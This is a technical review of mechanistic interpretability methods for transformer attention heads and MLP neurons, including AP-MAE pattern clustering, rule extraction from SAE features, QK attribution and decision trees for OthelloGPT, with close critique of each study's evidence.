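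Training used 150,000 batches of 480 patterns, 72 million in total, and took less than 100 GPU hours. The encoder has 101 million parameters and the decoder 25 million, so AP-MAE is small compared with the models it analyses.

### Clustering each head separately

Sorting needs only the encoder, which summarises each pattern as 512 numbers. Katzy and colleagues collected patterns on 11 tasks, with 10,000 inputs for each. In nine of the tasks, the language model had to restore a particular kind of Java token:

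- an identifier, such as a variable name;
- a true/false value, a string or a number;
- a boolean, mathematical or assignment operator;
- a closing bracket or the end of a line.

Katzy and colleagues chose code because a parser can find all of these places automatically. The tenth task hid a random stretch of the file, and the eleventh replaced the file with random tokens.

For the 15B model, this gave 211 million summaries. Clustering them all together would have meant comparing too many pairs, so Katzy and colleagues clustered the 110,000 summaries from each head separately. They first used UMAP to reduce each summary from 512 numbers to 8, aiming to keep similar patterns close together. They then used HDBSCAN to find dense groups, which doesn't require setting the number of groups in advance.

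Each head has its own clusters, so cluster 3 in one head is unrelated to cluster 3 in another. AP-MAE can therefore detect that a head switched from one pattern to another, but it does not produce a shared list of pattern types. A person still has to notice that two heads have similar clusters and name the pattern.

Katzy and colleagues did this for a few examples. They found diagonal bands, vertical lines on single tokens, and square shapes with dark diagonals that they had not seen described before. One cluster contained patterns with diagonals in different places, so the method can tolerate some changes in token order. But two patterns made of squares at different scales were put in different clusters, because the encoder compares whole images and does not detect a small motif at several sizes.

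They compare one of the diagonal patterns to an induction head, but the picture alone doesn't support this well. The head attends most to the few tokens just before the current one, as a head that reads recent tokens would. A similar pattern also appeared on random tokens, which seldom repeat when the vocabulary is large, so an induction head would have had almost nothing to match. Measuring the head's induction score on a repeated block would test this directly.

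The squares, however, did not appear in the examples from random tokens, and Katzy and colleagues suggest that they may be a sign of meaningful computation. This is a reasonable lead, but it rests on a small set of displayed patterns.

The number of clusters per head also varied between models. Most heads in the 3B model had only a few clusters. The 7B model had many more heads with a wide variety of clusters, especially in later layers, but the 15B model had fewer such heads than the 7B. With three models and no steady increase, it is hard to conclude much about the effect of size.

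### Predicting mistakes from patterns

Katzy and colleagues next asked whether the clusters could show when a completion was wrong. For each completion, they recorded which cluster every head's pattern fell into, which gave 720 labels for the 3B model and 1,920 for the 15B. They gave these labels to CatBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They trained a separate classifier for each task and measured its accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation.

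Half of the completions were right and half were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 55% to just over 70%, with the best result for line endings in the 15B model. Accuracy was 55% to 60% for identifiers, true/false values and strings, about the same as for random stretches of code. Attention patterns therefore carry some information about whether a completion is correct, but not much on most tasks.

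The line-ending classifier may also have scored well without detecting anything about mistakes. The right answer in this task is always a line ending, so the model is wrong whenever it continues the line, and a classifier could do well just by detecting that the model is about to continue. This shortcut isn't available in the identifier task, where the right answer varies, and accuracy there was much lower.

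A balanced test set also makes the classifier look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 completions right, and a classifier labels 70% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones correctly. It flags 70 of the 100 mistakes but also 270 correct completions, so about four in five of the completions it flags are correct. Katzy and colleagues also don't compare their classifiers with the probability that the language model gives to its own answer, which takes less compute to obtain.

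The classifier is more promising for choosing which heads to study. Katzy and colleagues used SHAP values, which divide a classifier's prediction among its inputs, to see which heads it relied on. In each task, a few heads accounted for most of the classifier's prediction, and these heads differed between tasks. This could save an analyst from having to patch all 1,920 heads, which is slower, provided the language model relies on the same heads as the classifier.

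### Removing the heads it points to

To test this, Katzy and colleagues set between 1 and 800 heads to zero at a time and ran the language model again. They chose heads with the highest SHAP values (associated with correct completions), the lowest values (associated with wrong ones), or values near zero, or picked heads at random. They ran each test on 1,000 completions that the model had originally got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong, and scored it as the number of mistakes corrected minus the number of right answers lost.

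Removing a few heads with extreme SHAP values often improved the model's accuracy. The largest net gain was 271 completions, for line endings in the 15B model. For strings, the task on which the classifiers did worst, the largest gain was 112, in the 3B model. The sign of a SHAP value describes how a head's pattern shifts the classifier's prediction. It doesn't show whether the head helps or harms the model, since accuracy improved after removing heads from either end of the SHAP ranking.

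Removing many of these heads made the model get every answer on the task wrong, including those it had previously gotten right.

| Model and task | Heads removed at collapse, high SHAP | Heads removed at collapse, low SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, strings | 200 | 100 |
| 3B, line endings | 400 | 200 |
| 7B, strings | about 200 | about 200 |
| 7B, line endings | about 400 | about 400 |

The unusual value of zero can't fully explain the collapse, because removing random heads, or heads with SHAP values near zero, caused only a gradual decline. The classifier had evidently found heads that matter more than average. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer, that removing a few heads settles the competition, and that the collapse comes when the last working circuit breaks. They did not trace any of the circuits and say this explanation needs more research.

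### What the 13.6% improvement means

Katzy and colleagues report in their abstract that removing heads can "increase accuracy by 13.6%". They don't show the calculation, but it matches their best net gain of 271 out of 2,000 completions, or 13.55%. If that is where the figure comes from, accuracy rose from 50% to about 63.6% on a test set built to be half mistakes. This was the best result from many combinations of task, model and number of heads, so some of the gain may be luck.

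The gain in ordinary use depends on how often the model is wrong. Let $w$ be the share of completions that are wrong, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the intervention corrects, and $l$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$wr - (1-w)l.$$

In the best test, $r - l = 0.271$, so the change in accuracy is $0.271w - (1-2w)l$. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time ($w = 0.1$), this is $0.0271 - 0.8l$. Accuracy therefore rises by at most 2.7 percentage points, when the intervention spoils no right answers, and it falls if the intervention spoils more than about 34 of every 1,000. Katzy and colleagues report only the net change, so $l$ is unknown.

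The line-ending task has the same weakness here as in the classification. Removing heads might just make the model more likely to end lines in general, which would correct mistakes in a test where ending the line is always right. Testing the model on cases where the line should continue would show whether this happened.

### Reusing the encoder on another model

Activation vectors differ in length between models, but for a 256-token input every model's attention patterns are 256 × 256. An encoder trained on one model can therefore process patterns from another. Katzy and colleagues trained an AP-MAE on patterns from each of the three StarCoder2 models, then measured each AP-MAE's reconstruction loss on patterns from all three. The table gives the mean loss in thousandths, with the standard deviation in brackets.

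| AP-MAE trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7.07 (2.12) | 7.78 (2.05) | 9.53 (2.76) |
| 7B | 7.55 (2.05) | 7.17 (2.12) | 9.29 (2.66) |
| 15B | 9.57 (3.35) | 10.05 (3.79) | 7.59 (2.42) |

The caption refers to a "Trained column", which suggests that the rows are the training models, though the original table's heading is somewhat ambiguous. The fair comparison is between encoders in the same column, because they were tested on the same patterns. The next table shows how much higher each encoder's loss is than that of the encoder trained on the tested model itself.

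| AP-MAE trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | – | +9% | +26% |
| 7B | +7% | – | +22% |
| 15B | +35% | +40% | – |

Swapping the two axes would change the individual figures but not the overall pattern. The rise would be 5% to 10% between the 3B and 7B models, and 26% to 35% in comparisons involving the 15B model.

Katzy and colleagues call this "minimal degradation" and note that the losses are often within one standard deviation of each other, which is true of four of the six transfers. But the standard deviation shows how much the loss varies from pattern to pattern, not how uncertain the average is. The rise of 7% to 9% between the two smaller models could fairly be called minor, but "minimal" is harder to justify for rises of 22% to 40%.

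The higher loss may not matter for sorting, because an encoder could reconstruct an unfamiliar model's patterns less accurately and still group them well. Katzy and colleagues tested only reconstruction across models, so they don't know whether the clusters or classifiers would still work with a different encoder. The clusters and classifiers belong to particular heads and would have to be rebuilt for a new model. All three models also come from the same family, and every input except the random tokens was Java.

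### The cost of capturing attention patterns

Patterns take a lot of space to store because their size grows with the square of the input length. At two bytes per weight, a 256-token pattern takes up 131 kilobytes, and the 1,920 patterns from one input to StarCoder2-15B take up about 250 megabytes. Saving all 72 million training patterns would need about 9.4 terabytes. An 8,192-token input to the 15B model would produce around 258 gigabytes of patterns. Leaving out the empty half of each pattern would only halve these numbers.

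Katzy and colleagues fixed the length at 256 tokens because of computational limits, and they acknowledge that patterns may look different at other lengths. Their data could not show a head retrieving information from a thousand tokens back.

FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention quickly, makes capture harder still because it works through the pattern in small blocks and never writes the complete table to the GPU's main memory. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a tool that copies internal values out of a running model. In the paper's tests, DMI-Lib slowed batch processing by 0.4% to 6.8% and live serving by about 6% on average. However, the paper lists attention patterns as inaccessible under FlashAttention unless someone modifies the GPU code.

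DMI-Lib can capture queries and keys, although this slightly changes the model's output at 16-bit precision. An analyst could save them and compute the patterns later, for selected heads only. If a head's queries and keys have 128 entries each, they take up about as much space as the pattern at 256 tokens, but only about a thirty-second as much at 8,192 tokens. The model may still produce data faster than the connection from the GPU to the main computer can carry it. Yu and colleagues point out that the tool then has to either slow the model down or skip some requests.

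### Whether attention explains behaviour

Researchers were arguing about what attention weights show before mechanistic interpretability took up transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review. They found that the weights, which many people read as the importance of each word, often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, such as the effect of deleting a word. They could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights give the same answer, neither reliably explains why the network gave it.

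Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so no trained network had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to give the same predictions with different attention. When they transferred the weights to a simpler model, the original weights helped it more than the alternatives did. They also found that on some of the tasks a network with equal weights for every word did nearly as well, so those tasks provide little evidence about attention either way. In their view, whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be the only one possible, a question that also arises with rival circuits.

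In another 2019 paper, *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith removed the words with the highest weights and checked whether the decision changed. Words with high weights tended to matter more, but ranking words by weight was often a poor way to find the few that would change the decision.

Attention weights are even harder to interpret in transformers because they have many heads and layers. By layer 9, the vector at the position of "Mary" contains information from other positions. A high weight on that position shows that the head read from it, but the information may have come from a different word.

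A strong line can also be misleading, because the pattern leaves out the values. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and a later token 0.1, but the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the later one's has length 5. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the output, and the later token contributes one of length 0.5. Most of the head's output comes from the later token, even though the heat map shows a strong line on the first. This is common with attention sinks, where the value vectors tend to be small.

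Even a large output from a head may not affect the answer, since later layers may not use it. An attention pattern therefore shows where a head reads from, but not what it copies or whether the copying affects the answer. An analyst has to test those separately, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers.

The AP-MAE experiments fit this view. The classifiers' accuracy shows that patterns are related to behaviour. Removing some of the selected heads changes the output, but setting a head to zero removes its values along with its pattern, so this doesn't show that the pattern was responsible. A researcher could test that by keeping the values and replacing the pattern with one from another input. Katzy and colleagues say their method finds places worth investigating and does not reveal the mechanism.

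More recent work mostly studies what an explanation needs besides attention, rather than whether attention is an explanation. Singh's (2026) survey of attention methods, *Not All Attention Is Equal*, concludes that attention patterns alone do not reliably identify the algorithm a model uses, and treats the ability to see the weights as only one part of interpretability. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* traces attention patterns back to their causes. It uses the matrices that produce queries and keys to isolate small signals that one component writes and a later head reads, and that provably affect where that head attends.

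## Turning attention into written rules

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses written rules to explain why a head attends from "speak" to "Montreal" and how this affects the next token. In one illustration, a Canadian city followed later by "speak" makes "English" more likely. The candidate rules come from the head's weights rather than its heat maps.

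The rules describe SAE features, which people usually explain by reading the texts that activate them most. If a feature makes "English" more likely after Canadian cities, an analyst reading those texts might conclude that it represents cities, Canada or languages. The texts are also a poor guide to what switches the feature off, because it is active in all of them.

### Attention scores and value scores

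The method uses two SAEs. One splits the vector entering the head at each position into input features, and the other splits the head's output into output features. If we ignore the first SAE's reconstruction error, the vector at position $i$ is $x_i = \sum_j f_j(x_i)\,d_j$, where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $f_j(x_i)$ is how active that feature is at position $i$.

Queries and keys are linear functions of these vectors, so their product splits into one term for every pair of features:

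$$a_{t,i} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\,f_k(x_i)\,\text{attn}(q,k)\Big), \qquad \text{attn}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k.$$

Here $a_{t,i}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $i$, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. The attention score, $\text{attn}(q,k)$, measures how strongly feature $q$ at the current position directs the head's attention to feature $k$ at another position. It matters only when both features are active.

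The activation of an output feature at position $t$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\,\text{val}(k)\Big), \qquad \text{val}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u,$$

where $W_V$ produces the head's values, $u$ is the direction that the second SAE uses to detect the output feature, and $\sigma$ is usually ReLU. The value score, $\text{val}(k)$, measures how far the output feature rises or falls when the head attends to $k$. Attention scores are the same for the whole head, but each output feature has its own value scores. The same attention to "Montreal" can therefore raise "French" and lower "English".

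For one output feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the key "If" has a value score of 0.139, and its attention score with the query "then" is 0.132. Both are positive, so the feature should be active on "then" when "If" appears earlier in the text. The texts that most strongly activate the feature fit this description.

Rules are easiest to read in the first layer, where each input vector corresponds to a single token. In later layers, an input feature may depend on several earlier words. Friedman and colleagues suggest chaining the rules across layers, but this makes them longer and leaves out the MLPs' contributions. Without chaining, someone has to name the features. Whether rules should be written in terms of SAE features at all is a separate question.

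### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

| Rule | Scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | High attention score, positive value score | [Canadian city] … speak → English |
| Absence | High attention score, negative value score | [Montreal] … speak ↛ English |
| Counting | Keys with positive and negative value scores compete | More mentions of Toronto and Vancouver than of Montreal → English |

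An output feature can have many skip-gram rules, joined by OR. A first-layer feature for cars, for example, has the keys "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", each with queries such as "sober". The list is long, but it is easy to read because its entries don't interact.

Absence rules interact with other rules because attention weights have to add up to 1. One first-layer feature is active on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but much less so if "twitter" appears in between. The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", while "twitter" has the higher attention score with "com" (0.097 against 0.079). If both keys are equally active and get equal attention, and we ignore all other tokens, the sum inside $\sigma$ falls from 0.119 without "twitter" to 0.5 × 0.119 − 0.5 × 0.007 = 0.056 with it. Nearly all of this drop comes from the attention that "://" loses, rather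 than from the negative value score.

A counting rule depends on how often words occur. In an invented example, each "Vancouver" has an attention weight of 1 before the softmax normalises the weights, and a value score of +1. Each "Montreal" has a weight of 2 and a value score of −1. With $n_V$ mentions of Vancouver and $n_M$ of Montreal, and no other tokens, the sum inside $\sigma$ is

$$\frac{n_V - 2n_M}{n_V + 2n_M}.$$

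The feature is active only if Vancouver appears more than twice as often as Montreal. Three mentions of Vancouver and one of Montreal give (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2, so the feature is active. Two mentions of Vancouver and one of Montreal give 0, and one of each gives −0.33, which ReLU turns into 0. Other tokens with value scores of zero would bring the result closer to zero without changing its sign. The skip-gram rule "[Vancouver] … speak → English" would wrongly predict an active feature in the two inactive cases.

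A head can also count occurrences of a single word if the first token acts as an attention sink. Suppose the first token has a weight of 4 and a value score of 0, and each "games" has a weight of 1 and a value score of 1. The head then outputs 1/5 = 0.2 for one "games", 0.33 for two and 0.5 for four. A feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small behaves roughly like this. Friedman and colleagues show four texts in which it reaches 0.79 where "games" appears four times, 0.63 where it appears three times, and 0.58 and 0.51 where it appears twice. They found only a few counting rules and don't estimate how common they are.

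### From 604 million pairs to 10,000

The input SAE has 24,576 features, so each head has 24,576² (about 604 million) possible pairs of a query feature and a key feature. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues cut these down in three steps.

1. Keep the 100 key features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of these keys, keep the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 pairs, or about one in 60,000.
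3. Rank the 10,000 pairs and use the best ones as rules.

One of the two rankings compared is weight-based. It multiplies a pair's attention score by its value score, so it needs no text, but it can rank pairs highly even if they never occur. In the "If … then" example, two of the queries listed for a second key, "Both", appear to stand for positions 69 and 81, although the test texts have only 64 tokens.

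The gradient-based ranking multiplies each pair's attention score by a mask set to 1, then calculates how much the output feature would change over a small set of training texts if the mask changed slightly. The ranking favours pairs that matter in real text, but it can miss pairs that are rare in the training set.

Neither ranking can recover a pair lost in the first two steps. Keys with negative value scores are excluded unless fewer than 100 keys have positive ones, so absence rules need a separate search. Keys that mainly direct attention also tend to be excluded. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an output feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. Position determines where the head attends and the adjective determines the effect, so no single key feature has both high attention and high value scores.

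### How well the rules predict GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and sampled 100 features per head. For each feature, they collected the texts that activated it most and an equal number of random texts in which it was inactive. The main text reports 100 of each, split into two sets, while the appendix reports 150 of each, split into three. In both versions, 50 active and 50 inactive examples are left for testing.

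The rules predict that a feature is active if, for any kept pair, the query feature is active at the current position and the key feature is active there or earlier. Both scores must be positive. This test ignores how much attention the key receives in competition with other tokens.

Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well. Adding rules improved the approximation. The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules than the weight-based ranking, but its precision was lower. Part of the precision gap may come from the scoring, which sets precision to 1 when the rules for a feature never predict that it is active. This favors a ranking that leaves more features without any predictions.

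F1 was lower in later layers, which also needed more rules. The layer averages in the paper's chart range from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the number of rules. Always predicting "active" on this test would give a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67, so much of the plotted range is below what an analyst could get without any rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the SAE features themselves may partly explain the weaker results in later layers. Longer chains of dependence are another possible cause, since a skip-gram rule has only two conditions.

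### How common absence rules are

To look for absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took one strong skip-gram pair for each output feature and searched for a distractor, a key with a higher attention score for the same query and a negative value score. They report several figures for how common distractors are.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over a fourth | Features in the first layer |
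| Over a third | Skip-gram features in the first layer |
| A majority | Skip-gram features across the model |
| 5% to 25% | Texts with the skip-gram pattern that also contain the distractor |

The first two figures seem to be shares of different totals, although the paper doesn't explain the difference. The majority is compatible with both because distractors become more common in later layers. The last figure counts texts rather than features and better indicates how often an absence rule could matter in practice.

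The search could miss some distractors and overstate the importance of others. A key with a value score of +0.001 would have affected the web-address feature almost exactly as "twitter" did, but wouldn't count as a distractor. One suitable key among 24,576 is enough for the search to find a distractor, even though that key may hardly ever appear alongside the skip-gram pair. The main text defines the strongest pair as the key with the highest value score and that key's best query, but the appendix defines it as the pair with the highest product of the two scores.

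Friedman and colleagues also tested distractors directly in the first layer. They put up to four copies of the word that most activates the distractor in front of texts containing the skip-gram pattern. The output feature's average activation fell as they added copies. Any extra word would take some attention, so repeating the test with neutral words would show how much of the fall was due to the distractor.

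### What the balanced test leaves out

The test contains very few near misses. For the web-address feature, the active examples are those with the highest activations, which are unlikely to contain a distractor, and most of the random inactive examples contain no web address. Skip-gram rules can therefore do well even if they fail whenever "twitter" appears. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of examples favours recall over precision.

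The balanced test also inflates precision, as it did for Katzy and colleagues' classifiers. Rules that detect 90% of active cases and wrongly flag 10% of inactive ones as active have a precision of 90% on this test. If the feature is active at 1% of positions in ordinary text, the same rules have a precision of only about 8% there.

The test also leaves out weak activations and scores only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. This matters most for counting rules, where the number of mentions can change how strongly a feature activates without changing whether it activates. Friedman and colleagues didn't put the rules back into GPT-2 small in place of a head, so we don't know how well they would satisfy the replaceability axioms.

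### Explaining attention on one prompt

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula to explain single prompts instead of a head's general behaviour. Its method, query-key (QK) attribution, splits the attention score between two positions into contributions from pairs of active features and lists the largest. If 50 features are active at each position, the method needs to consider only 2,500 of the 604 million pairs.

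The method also keeps terms that Friedman and colleagues leave out. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the full score as the sum over feature pairs plus terms from the query and key biases, which are constants that a head adds to its queries and keys. The terms involving the key bias are the same for every position a head could attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. The product of the query bias and the key features remains, and it makes a head attend more to positions with certain features, whatever the current word is.

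Kamath and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answered a multiple-choice question, some heads tended to attend to correct answers regardless of the query. They did so more strongly when the context called for an answer. When the researchers moved the "correct answer" features to a wrong option, the model's choice changed. A list of rules made only of feature pairs would miss this general preference for correct answers.

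Kamath and colleagues connect attention with its effect by calculating a "head loading" for each link between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next. The loading is the product of the two features' activations, the attention weight, and a number for how strongly the head turns one feature into the other. This last number plays the same role as Friedman and colleagues' value score.

In one test, Haiku was given a prompt that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended in "Aunt". QK attribution suggested that the heads carrying "Sally" forward attended to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of selected heads, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result, probably because other heads compensated, as in GPT-2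 small's name-mover circuit. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, intervening on less than half as many heads was enough.

When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku used some heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others that do so when they don't. The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A list of skip-gram rules would need a separate entry for every matching pair, even though one simple relation may cover them all.

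QK attribution doesn't directly explain the final attention weights, because those weights also depend on the scores at every other position. Kamath and colleagues still had to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) objects that head loadings are spread over many heads and so rarely give a simple circuit.

### Finding the directions a head compares

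Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for a small set of directions that covers a whole family of matches. For each query, they take one key that matches it on a chosen property and another that doesn't, with everything else the same. They average the products of queries and keys in each group and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_{\text{match}}^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_{\text{no match}}^\top].$$

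Here $q$ and $k$ are the head's query and key vectors. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its strongest directions, then shows which parts of the query and key the head uses to compare this property.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads trained to match two known properties. It recovered the right number of dimensions for each property as long as the head had room for both. Otherwise, the head stored the properties in overlapping directions and the estimates became unreliable. In heads with enough room, swapping both properties between two keys moved all the attention from one key to the other, while swapping random directions of the same size moved much less.

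The method was then applied to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, including to heads that pick out list items from a requested category. It shows how much of an attention score the chosen properties explain and how much they leave unexplained. But a person has to choose the properties and build the matching pairs, so the method can miss a property no one thought to test.

Other methods, including the one in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, start from the model's weights. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) includes experiments on a toy head trained to attend whenever certain pairs of features are present. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key matrices into smaller parts. In one example, key parts in layer 2 respond to opening brackets, while a query part seems to depend partly on information about closing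 brackets from a layer 1 head. A single skip-gram rule leaves out this dependence across layers.

### Writing a program for each head

A rule can also be a short program that predicts a head's attention pattern directly from the text. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4 the strongest 2.5% of a head's attention weights on simple stories and asked it to write Python functions that reproduce them. They scored each function, showed Claude examples of the function's best and worst predictions, and let it revise the function once. The final library had 1,664 programs for four models and cost about $150 to produce.

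The score is the overlap between the real pattern $A$ and the predicted pattern $\hat A$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}.$$

Choosing the best program in the library for each head gave an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B. The best program was usually written for a different head. This was true of 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, so most of the original programs had not captured anything specific to their own head.

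Attention sinks can greatly raise the overlap. Suppose a head always gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and a name 0.1. A program that puts all its weight on the first token has an overlap of 0.9/1.1, or 82%, but misses the name entirely. Programs that mostly attend to the first token were the best fit for a substantial share of GPT-2's heads. Sinks may also help explain why Hayes and colleagues, who predicted attention patterns, found later layers in GPT-2 easier to approximate, while Friedman and colleagues, who predicted the features a head writes, found the opposite.

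Unlike Friedman and colleagues, they put their programs back into the models, keeping each head's values but replacing its attention pattern with the program's. They started with the heads that had the highest overlap. With 25% of heads replaced, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of heads had been replaced.

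Switching the same heads off was a harder baseline for the programs to beat. In TinyLlama, it did about as little damage as using the programs until roughly a quarter of the heads had been replaced or switched off. In GPT-2, the two methods performed almost the same on question-answering tests until that share reached about half. Hayes and colleagues conclude that many of the heads they replaced first were attention sinks the model could almost do without. The better evidence for the programs comes from the heads replaced later, where using a program did less damage than switching the head off.

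### Training a model to attend to less

Another way to get shorter explanations is to change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every link between two positions in a head. The gate is open with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is here the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Training then reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a limit:

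$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|G_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $|G_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$. If the loss is below $\tau$, the training procedure puts more pressure on the gates, and if the loss goes above $\tau$, it eases off.

After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. For GPT-2, that is fewer than ten links per head in a 64-token text. Draye and colleagues allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 in OLMo, which raises perplexity by about 2% and 4%, respectively.

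The circuits also became smaller. On a task of copying a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across all tasks and both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Explaining a connection between two features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions on average, and calculating a full graph of these connections took several minutes instead of several hours.

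Sparse attention makes it easier to see which positions matter, but each remaining link can still depend on many pairs of features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five links carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small". Draye and colleagues then had to look for the features behind those links, and found "opposite" and "large" features on the key side and features for bracketed words on the query side. They say this agrees with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of a similar prompt in Haiku, but there the "opposite" features acted on the query side, so the two models may solve the task differently.

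The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation. The fine-tuned model predicts text almost as well as the original but may not use the same mechanism. An analyst explaining the original model would still have to test whether any rule found in the sparse version also holds in the original.

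## Fitting decision trees to neurons

The rules extracted from attention heads don't cover the MLPs. A decision tree can describe an MLP neuron if the analyst can list yes/no questions about the input that might help predict the neuron's activation. This is easy for a board game because the analyst can draw the questions from its rules and a computer can answer them exactly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen et al., 2025) fits trees to the neurons of a transformer that predicts moves in Othello. Ordinary text has no board, so the analyst needs another source of questions.

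### The model and the game

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs, along a row, column or diagonal, lies between it and another of the player's discs. The discs in that line then change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn.

Li and colleagues built OthelloGPT in 2023. It has eight layers, each with 2,048 MLP neurons, and about 25 million parameters. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn, and its best prediction is to spread the probability evenly over all legal moves. The model receives only the list of moves so far, not the board.

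The model still learned the rules well. *How High Is 0.6* (2026) reports that it predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions, and in 98.67% of positions after a missed turn, which the input doesn't mark. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) used a stricter measure, the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves. This rose as the game went on and reached 7.1% at move 58.

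Researchers can also read the board from the model's activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one property. Li and colleagues' linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" had error rates above 20%. Nanda and colleagues then labelled squares "mine", "theirs" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, and their probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of layer 4 onwards (counting from 0). Singh and colleagues used the same labels in their decision trees.

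### Growing the tree

For each position, the tree can use 320 yes/no questions:

- whether each of the 64 squares is mine, theirs or empty (192 questions);
- whether each square was the last move (64);
- whether the last move flipped the disc on each square (64).

A regression tree predicts the size of a neuron's activation. The fitting algorithm tries every question on all the positions and keeps the one that splits them into two groups with the most similar activations within each group. It then splits each group the same way. When it stops, each leaf predicts the average activation of the positions in it.

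Singh and colleagues allowed at most four questions on any path, so a tree could have at most 16 leaves. The algorithm could not split a group of fewer than 100 positions or create a leaf with fewer than 50. They trained on 6,000 games, or about 350,000 positions if they used every move, so a leaf could hold as little as 0.014% of the data. The trees therefore stay simple mainly because of the depth limit.

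They chose 6,000 games after trying between 60 and 30,000. Using more than 6,000 hardly raised the number of neurons with an F1 above 0.7. This test used trees of depth 8, which generally need more data than trees of depth 4, so 6,000 games should be enough for the smaller trees. The test doesn't show that 4 is the right depth.

They also fitted trees that predict only whether a neuron is on, meaning its activation is above 10% of its highest value in the training data. This threshold depends on a single extreme position. If a neuron normally peaks at 5, it counts as on above 0.5, but one unusual board with an activation of 10 would raise the threshold to 1 and change many labels from on to off.

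The answers to the 320 questions came from the rules of the game, so the trees might use information the model doesn't have. To check this, Singh and colleagues fitted trees to the board state that probes decoded from the model's activations. These trees performed about as well.

### From tree to sentence

Suppose an invented neuron has the following tree. The squares C0, D1, E2 and F3 lie next to each other on a diagonal.

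| Path through the tree | Average activation |
|---|---|
| D1 is not theirs | 0.0 |
| D1 is theirs, C0 is not empty | 0.1 |
| D1 is theirs, C0 is empty, E2 is theirs, F3 is mine | 1.8 |
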